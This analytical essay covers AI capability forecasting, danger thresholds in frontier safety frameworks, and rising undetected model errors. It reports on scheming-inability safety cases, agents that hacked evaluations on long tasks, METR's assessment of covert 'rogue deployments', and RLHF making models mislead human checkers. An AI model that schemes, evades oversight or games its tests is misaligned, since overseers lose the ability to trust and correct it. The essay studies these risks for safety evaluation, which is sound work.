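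The two results are compatible because one measures answers to written questions and the other measures what beginners manage to do at a laboratory bench, where patience, dexterity and knowing which question to ask all matter. Together they show why "AI will soon be able to do virology" is too vague to forecast. An expert could have expected success on the written test years too late and still been far too optimistic about the bench. The trial used models from mid-2025. After learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of the group with language models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and that forecast needs checking as much as the earlier one did.

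Forecasting errors have varied by question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and found that participants had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 points too low. For simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60%, and the corrected result was 72.6%.

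These forecasts were for a score on an existing test one year ahead, so people could extend the trend from recent results. Predicting the year in which a model will first do something is much harder, especially if nobody has measured how close current models are.

Extrapolating a recent trend can also give a poor estimate. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, predicted how long a software task the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a person. The best figure was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by year's end. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In February the evaluator METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's figure at about 12 hours. *Revisiting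 a prediction ten months early* (2026), on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the January forecast much too conservative and replaces it with a guess of over 100 hours.

The measurement behind that revision had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra relied more on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. Cotra also doubted that METR could build enough longer tasks to measure models through the rest of the year. A test with too few difficult tasks can show that a model has passed an old limit, but not where the new one is.

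### Which failures people remember

The trophies, the llamas and the grids are too unrepresentative to show that every limit will be overcome. A failure becomes famous if it is short, funny and obvious to anyone. Developers are also most likely to hear about such failures, can test for them most easily, and can fix them by training on similar examples. Vaguer complaints get less attention and last longer. In 2022 Marcus named a lack of stability and trustworthiness as the core problem, and in the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

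The ARC-AGI series has its own selection effect. Its designers build each version around what current models do badly and move on once models do it well. As a result, the newest version always shows a large gap between people and machines, while the older versions suggest that every gap closes. The Foundation openly describes the gap it measures as a moving target.

Critics and enthusiasts also cite different examples. Alexander can point to prompts that later models got right, and Marcus to new ones that they get wrong. A fair record would start from a list of claims written down at the same time, each with a test and a date, and count both the claims that held and those that failed. The forecasting tournaments come closest to this, so their results deserve more weight than any collection of anecdotes, including the ones about GPT-2.

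Even allowing for selection effects, specific failures have tended not to last. Newer models got most of Marcus's published examples right within about two and a half years, all five image prompts within three years, and most of ARC-AGI-3 within nine months. Anyone relying on a specific failure, such as a model's inability to complete a particular task, should expect it to end within a few years, and possibly within months. We can't make a similar estimate for broad weaknesses, because hardly anyone has defined them well enough to tell when they have ended.

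Giving a limit an expiry date is more useful than predicting exactly when it will fall. If a mistake could cause serious harm, the date should come from the early end of the forecast range, because an unnecessary retest does far less harm than relying on a limit that no longer holds. A new model should trigger a retest before that date, and so should a new harness, because changing two settings was enough to triple a score on the same model. The retest should include new items as well as the old ones. If a model passes only the old items, its developer may have fixed the examples without fixing the weakness. If it passes both, the old limit no longer holds for that kind of task, and the tester needs harder items to find the new limit.

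## Deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold

Companies set their capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, the policies they publish for their most capable models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, developers use the frameworks to name abilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough protection, and explain how test results affect development and release. One such ability is helping people with a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, evaluators might have novices simulate the main steps with and without the model, much as in the laboratory trial on virus-related tasks.

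If the model gives little help, the company can release it with lighter safeguards. A mistake at this point leaves a dangerous model with too little protection.

### Safeguards when the answer is uncertain

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's pre-release tests, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Claude Fable 5.1, the same model configured for general use, with the previous Fable's biological safeguards.

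Even a long run of failed attempts sets only an upper limit on a model's success rate, so testers can rarely rule an ability out. A company that waits for proof of danger will sometimes act too late. It can instead keep safeguards in place until there is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and testers can roughly calculate how strong that evidence has to be.

Suppose a model with a dangerous ability would cause 1,000 units of damage without safeguards, and safeguards would prevent 90% of it. Running them has drawbacks equivalent to 20 units of damage, whether or not the model has the ability. If q is the probability that it does, the safeguards prevent 900q units on average, so they are worth running whenever q is above 20/900, or about 2%. With these invented numbers, a tester who is 90% sure that the model lacks the ability hasn't justified removing the safeguards, because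 q is still 10%.

Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches those levels. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level either. How safe this assumption is depends on how much models can improve between rounds.

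### DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, divide it into two branches:

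1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind does not have to show that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder. It supports the first claim with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous behaviour.

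How much safety margin two missing abilities provide depends on whether errors in judging them are independent. If DeepMind had a 10% chance of being wrong about each, and the errors were independent, it would have a 1% chance of being wrong about both. But models may recognise that they are being tested or underperform on purpose, which could make the evidence on both abilities unreliable at once.

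#### What the reviewers made of the tests

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little input from DeepMind. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of the ways it could be wrong. They weighed each test result by how much more likely it would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it.

Suppose a model without the ability fails a set of tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail them only 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by 19. But if the tests resemble real work so poorly that a model with the ability would also fail half the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.9. A reviewer who initially put the chance that the ability was missing at 50% would then raise it to 66%, compared with 95% with the better tests. These numbers are invented,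 as the reviewers declined to publish their own because such estimates are highly subjective and the test results overlap.

Instead they graded the evidence in words. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness.

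There are several gaps between the tests and deployment. The situational-awareness tests cover a narrow range, and the stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests. It is also unclear whether "the model" includes the surrounding tools, memory and other software, which can change what it achieves. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

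#### Whether severe harm takes stealth

The reviewers' objection to the first branch is more damaging. If a model can cause severe harm without being very stealthy, proving that it isn't very stealthy gives little protection, however good the tests are.

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees to do the same. The reviewers found only a short analogy to support this, with no case studies or formal threat modelling. They also doubt the analogy, because AI systems act faster than people, can all make the same error at once, and may produce more output than anyone can check.

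They give two accidents as counterexamples, in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

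Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion, and it is unclear whether DeepMind meant its case to cover accidents. But CrowdStrike's update shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A scheming model could disguise such a change as an honest mistake. This would take some stealth, but perhaps less than the most skilled humans have, so the first branch needs more evidence than an analogy.

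#### Moving the weight away from inability

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research. That standard may be unfair to a research paper, but a company relying on the same argument would have to meet it. The company's own work would also undermine the argument, because developers are trying to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, which make a product more useful. The reviewers therefore want any such case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

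Two of the reviewers later tried to build on DeepMind's case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Their version withdraws the assumption about oversight that it inherited from DeepMind and develops a separate argument about oversight of the agent's code. The new argument faces three challenges about timing:

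- how long the company takes to respond once it detects a problem;
- how much more capable the model becomes during the period the argument covers;
- what happens to code that is already in shipped products.

Oversight of this kind may still work after a model gains a dangerous ability, whereas an inability argument fails as soon as that happens.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on more than the models' limited abilities. Only one of its eight main claims about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

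### When models stop failing

An inability argument needs examples of a model failing, but many tests now provide few because models pass them almost completely. Such tests are called saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

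METR's best-known measure was meant to avoid a fixed ceiling. This is the 50% time horizon, which Cotra's forecasts were about: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its results. If H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

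1 / (1 + (t / H)^b).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon from the same curve. It equals H × (1/4)^(1/b), where H is the 50% horizon. If H is 12 hours and b is set to 1 for simplicity, the 80% horizon is three hours.

Neither number quite fits a decision about danger. Someone who misuses a model may be content with one success in ten attempts, which the same curve gives for tasks of 108 hours. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised might require 99% success, which the curve gives only for tasks of about seven minutes. A single horizon can therefore make a model look too weak to be dangerous or too unreliable to be useful, depending on the success rate chosen.

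#### Why the intervals are so wide

If a model solves most of the longest tasks in the collection, METR has to estimate H from the few it fails. Suppose there are ten tasks of 16 hours each and b is still 1. Seven successes imply a horizon of about 37 hours, while nine imply 144 hours, nearly four times as long.

This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was so wide. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the rate horizons had been doubling. METR had recently more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, but there were still too few. The measurement could not have shown whether the model was above or below a policy threshold of, say, 40 hours.

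Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive. METR can measure how long a task takes by paying people to do it. In a separate study of software developers, METR at first paid $150 an hour. At that rate, having three people attempt each of 30 month-long tasks (160 hours each) would cost about $2.2 million. The work would take at least a month, and the model's developer might release a new model in the meantime. Estimating the times is cheaper but adds another source of error.

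Testers also need to check runs that appear successful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June notes that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. If testers count those runs as successes, the horizon overstates what the agent can do without cheating. Excluding them could also mislead, because the ability to get round a test's rules matters for safety.

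Software tasks also have clear criteria for success and let an agent check its own work, so an agent that can complete long software tasks may not be able to complete equally long tasks of other kinds. METR found that agents could finish easily checked projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

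#### Combining several kinds of evidence

In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR considered whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also gathered information from the four companies about how they used their best internal models.

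METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This too is an inability argument, but it is more careful than a claim that the agents are harmless, because it specifies what they cannot do and how hard the company would have to look. METR also expected the argument to stop holding soon, since it thought more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

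### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

If AI models speed up the work of building better ones, other dangerous abilities may arrive sooner and leave companies less time to prepare. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore has a threshold for AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the wording of the policy, which gives two ways to reach it:

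1. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate.

For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the progress it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

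This threshold is defined by the pace of progress rather than by any one model's abilities, so a model's failure on a test cannot show that the company is below it. The words "or expects" also let Anthropic declare the threshold met before the evidence is complete.

#### Two findings in two days

Anthropic's published position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

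| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
| 1 September | System card for Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
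| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic had met the threshold |

In the filing of 10 November, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic said it had made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. The previous day's system card assessed a single model, so both findings can be true. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers. METR (2026) tested an early version before release and also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

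The best argument for basing the decision on expectations is that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The errors about virology showed that informed forecasts can be years too early or too late. A false alarm would probably do less harm than failing to raise one, but a company that can decide it has met a threshold because of what it expects could also use private expectations to decide that it hasn't.

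#### What METR could see

METR had better access than other outsiders. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

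Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate, based on benchmark scores, that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, 0.72 of the extra 0.9 would come from AI, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That would be enough for Anthropic's policy, which requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling, but not necessarily all of it.

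The policy sets the threshold at 2, and the interval includes values above and below it. Someone who requires strong evidence that progress has doubled would conclude that Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold, while someone who requires strong evidence that it has *not* doubled would treat the threshold as met. The measurement cannot settle who should bear the burden of proof, but a company could decide that in advance, for example by acting as soon as the upper end of the interval passes 2.

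People who know the evidence well disagree too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

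Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the October assessment that the company has now crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which gives some support to Anthropic's decision to act on its expectations.

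### What can replace a list of failures

When a model passes the available tests, or the threshold concerns the pace of progress, a company needs other evidence. Anthropic has used its staff's judgement and an index of benchmark scores. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a third option.

#### Staff judgement

People who work with a model every day can notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers. They can also be badly wrong about how much the model helps them, and they work for the company whose model they are judging.

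In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. In an external review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

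Estimates of productivity have similar problems. In a survey, Anthropic's staff seemed to report that they had become four times as productive with a Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. It also suggests that Anthropic publish the views of named leaders on a precisely defined measure, such as how much faster people do their work.

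Experiments are better in principle but have become harder to run. In METR's early-2025 study, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39% longer). METR believes AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not reliably report how long they spent on each task.

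Cotra works backward from the assumption that overall progress has doubled to calculate how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If growth in computing power has not sped up, all the extra progress must come from better methods, which must then be arriving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

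Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take four to nine times (2² to 3²) as much effective labour. Because new ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report informally.

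The agreement depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. For methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need 3.7 times as much labour if its exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 21 times as much if it were 0.3. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. The calculation shows that a twelvefold speedup is possible without a twelvefold rise in the pace of progress, but it does not show that the staff are right.

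In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with the level of safeguards it chose, but he thinks the company's whole decision process was breaking down and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5. A correct decision about one model is poor evidence for the method if the decision rested mostly on the staff's general impression.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

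The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges results from many benchmarks into a single scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, then looks for the values that best fit the scores, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Models do not all have to take the same tests, because the shared benchmarks link them. Anthropic uses its own version, called AECI, and METR's estimate of 1.9 comes from it.

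The index reduces the problem of saturation but does not remove it. When a = 1, a model that improves from one unit below a benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it raises its score from 27% to 73%. The same two-unit improvement from three units above to five raises the score only from 95% to 99%, and a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could hide that gain. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the index becomes less precise when Anthropic most needs to detect a change.

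METR's estimate of the speedup also depends on the data and method. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Until someone finds out which, the index is too imprecise to determine whether the speedup has reached a threshold of 2.

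Two models with the same score on an index of general capability could differ greatly in virology or hacking. The index can therefore help with a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but it can't replace a test of whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

#### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, the loss over N tokens is

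L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

Suppose the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, meaning the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Loss avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks. It needs no answer key, and measuring it over millions of tokens makes it very precise. Models also don't soon reach its minimum, which is set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Developers can measure loss before turning the model into a product, so it gives earlier warning than benchmark scores from finished models.

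But two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Even one model's results can change while its loss stays the same, as they did when OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training a pretrained model to reason can also greatly extend its abilities, and a loss measured before that training doesn't reflect the gain.

Comparing the loss of different companies' models is difficult too. The models must predict the same text, which none of them has seen in training, and researchers must adjust for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. A given fall in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of progress. To say that progress has doubled, someone would have to convert the loss into another unit, such as the computing power that older methods would have needed to reach it.

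Because loss is an average, it also barely changes when a model improves at a rare skill. If one token in 100,000 concerns the laboratory methods used to make a virus, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, its overall loss falls by only 0.00001. A company could use loss to look for a change in the general pace of progress, but it would still have to test a model on biology to decide whether the model has reached CB-2.

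## When better output calls for tighter control

A company can be confident that its model is below every danger threshold and still have reason to tighten control. Thresholds concern what a model can do, but unnoticed mistakes in ordinary work also harm people. As models improve, people use them for more work and may catch a smaller share of the mistakes. A stronger model can also do more damage if it behaves badly or someone misuses it.

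### Counting the errors that nobody catches

The number of mistakes that get past the people checking a model's work is

undetected errors = uses × error rate × share missed by checking.

Imagine a company that has a model draft replies to customers, which staff check before sending. It then switches to a better model and gives it more of the work. With invented numbers:

| | Uses | Error rate | Errors made | Share missed | Undetected errors |
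|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| New model | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 40% | 80 |

The model's error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but eight times as many errors reach customers. The model is used ten times as often, and staff miss four times as large a share of its errors, so the number of undetected errors has changed by a factor of 10 × 4 ÷ 5 = 8. To get back to 10 undetected errors without using the model less, staff would have to miss only 5% of errors, half the share they missed at the start.

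Whether the company should tighten control depends on more than the total number of errors. Each reply is now slightly less likely to contain an uncaught error (0.8% instead of 1%). If employees used to write the other 9,000 replies and made uncaught errors in 2% of them, those replies contained 180 errors, so customers are better off with the new model. If nobody wrote those replies before, customers now receive 70 more errors than they used to, and the company has to weigh those errors against the value of the extra replies.

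*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example about a regulator. If AI helps companies submit three times as many applications, and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. *Flow-by-Flow* also argues that human reviewers can check only so much, however motivated they are. In the customer-service example, staff with time to read 1,000 drafts could read only a tenth of 10,000. If they caught 90% of the errors in the drafts they read, 91% of all errors, or 182, would still reach customers.

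### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Undetected errors can increase even if nobody uses the model more. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and practical jobs such as putting a list of medicines in order. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million replies into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covered refusals, excuses and text that did not answer the question.

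Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than models without that training, but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The older models had rarely admitted ignorance, and much of their avoidance was text that made no sense as an answer, but users could see at once that such replies were useless.

Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gives no real answer to 50 and gets 10 wrong, while a later one gets 70 right, avoids 5 and gets 25 wrong. If readers miss 30% of the wrong answers, the average number they accept rises from 3 to 7.5, although the later model is much more accurate. (These numbers are invented too.)

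Zhou and colleagues also looked for a range of questions easy enough that people could safely skip checking the answers, and found almost none. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Volunteers who judged the models' answers typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong ones as right, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. The volunteers did well only on easy sums and on many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. Most of the volunteers were not experts, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length.

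Later tests show that the trend has persisted but was not inevitable. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at declining unanswerable questions, and that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which avoids errors but leaves users without many answers. Two smaller models on the same test were equally accurate, but one gave false answers to 30% of the questions and the other to 59%, because the first declined more often.

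The most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. That share is only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, gets 68% of the questions right and has a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gets about 22% of the questions wrong, or about two-thirds of those it does not get right. The most accurate model on this test is therefore far from the most cautious, and a company that chooses a model by accuracy alone may have more wrong answers to catch.

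Some error rates have barely changed. Models that write code sometimes refer to software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models often invent. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their references to packages used invented names. The best model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.6%. Because the rate is flat, the number of invented names rises in proportion to the use of coding models.

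### Why checkers miss more

People tend to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, but even when they stay alert, they can miss a larger share of its errors if those errors are smaller. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% of those that were two points off, and 55% of those that were four points off.

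If better models eliminate large errors first, a higher share of the remaining errors will be hard to detect. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of two-, three- and four-point errors. If the experts catch 29%, 41% and 55% of these, respectively, they would miss 58% of all errors. A better model that avoids the four-point errors would make a third fewer errors, but the same experts would miss 65% of them. The number of undetected errors would still fall by about a quarter, but a manager who looks only at the error rate would expect it to fall by a third.

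Training can also make errors more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. The training did not make the models better at difficult reading questions or programming problems, but it made people with three to ten minutes per answer more likely to accept wrong ones. The false approval rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had tried to make the models deceptive, but when people reward answers that look right, a model can improve its score by making its answers more convincing.

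Better tools can reduce the share of errors that reviewers miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. It caught substantially more planted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but reviewers working with it raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

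In a more recent experiment, reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model caught more errors when it was allowed more lookups. It checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements, and each lookup showed it one line. It caught none of the planted errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each level had only 25 faulty drafts, and the task had exact answers, so the perfect score may not carry over to messier work.

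In the experiment, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. A model with a 2% error rate therefore doesn't warrant a full check. But if the company uses the better model for work where a missed error loses 100 hours, the threshold falls to 0.45% and a full check is worthwhile again. A better model may need more checking than the one it replaced if it is used for more important work.

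### How errors build up in long answers

The formula uses a single error rate, but errors are not spread evenly through a long answer. In July 2026 Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often models made claims that a web search did not support, at different points in their answers. The study covered eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three sets of factual questions. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on one of the sets:

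| Parameters | Supported claims, whole answer | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| 4 billion | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% |
| 14 billion | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% |

The title overstates the finding. Larger models start with far fewer unsupported claims and still make fewer at the end, although their rate rises faster in relative terms. Combining the last two columns gives a rough final rate of 28% for the largest model and 72% for the smallest. The trend also has exceptions, such as the 14-billion-parameter model.

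Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model commits itself to a bad guess and then builds on it. The study compares each model with a stronger one at every token. For a possible next token x, let

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the probability from the model and p_O the probability from the stronger one. Averaging over the tokens the model might choose,

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

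The average measures how far apart the two models are overall. The variance is high when they agree about most tokens but the smaller model gives a few of them much too high a probability. If the smaller model picks one of those tokens, the mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. Both terms shrank as models grew, but the variance shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion.

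One unsupported claim also makes another more likely. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. After an unsupported claim, the larger model's next claim was still unsupported less often, about 50% of the time compared with 80% for the smallest.

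To test the explanation, Chakrabarti adjusted the models' probabilities to reduce the variance without changing the average. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the adjustment is not yet a practical remedy because it needs a stronger model running alongside.

In the study, a reviewer who read only the openings of the largest model's answers would have found 11% of the claims unsupported, compared with about 25% across whole answers. Software that looks for signs of the model's uncertainty can also miss follow-on errors. A common measure of uncertainty was 28% to 34% lower for these errors than for the first error in a run, although they were nearly four times as common. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore check what comes after it especially carefully.

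The study tested fairly small models with reasoning switched off and used a Claude model to judge the claims. It didn't cover code, conversation or answers based on supplied documents, so its percentages shouldn't be used directly in the formula for a current commercial model.

### What a good record is worth once a model is stronger

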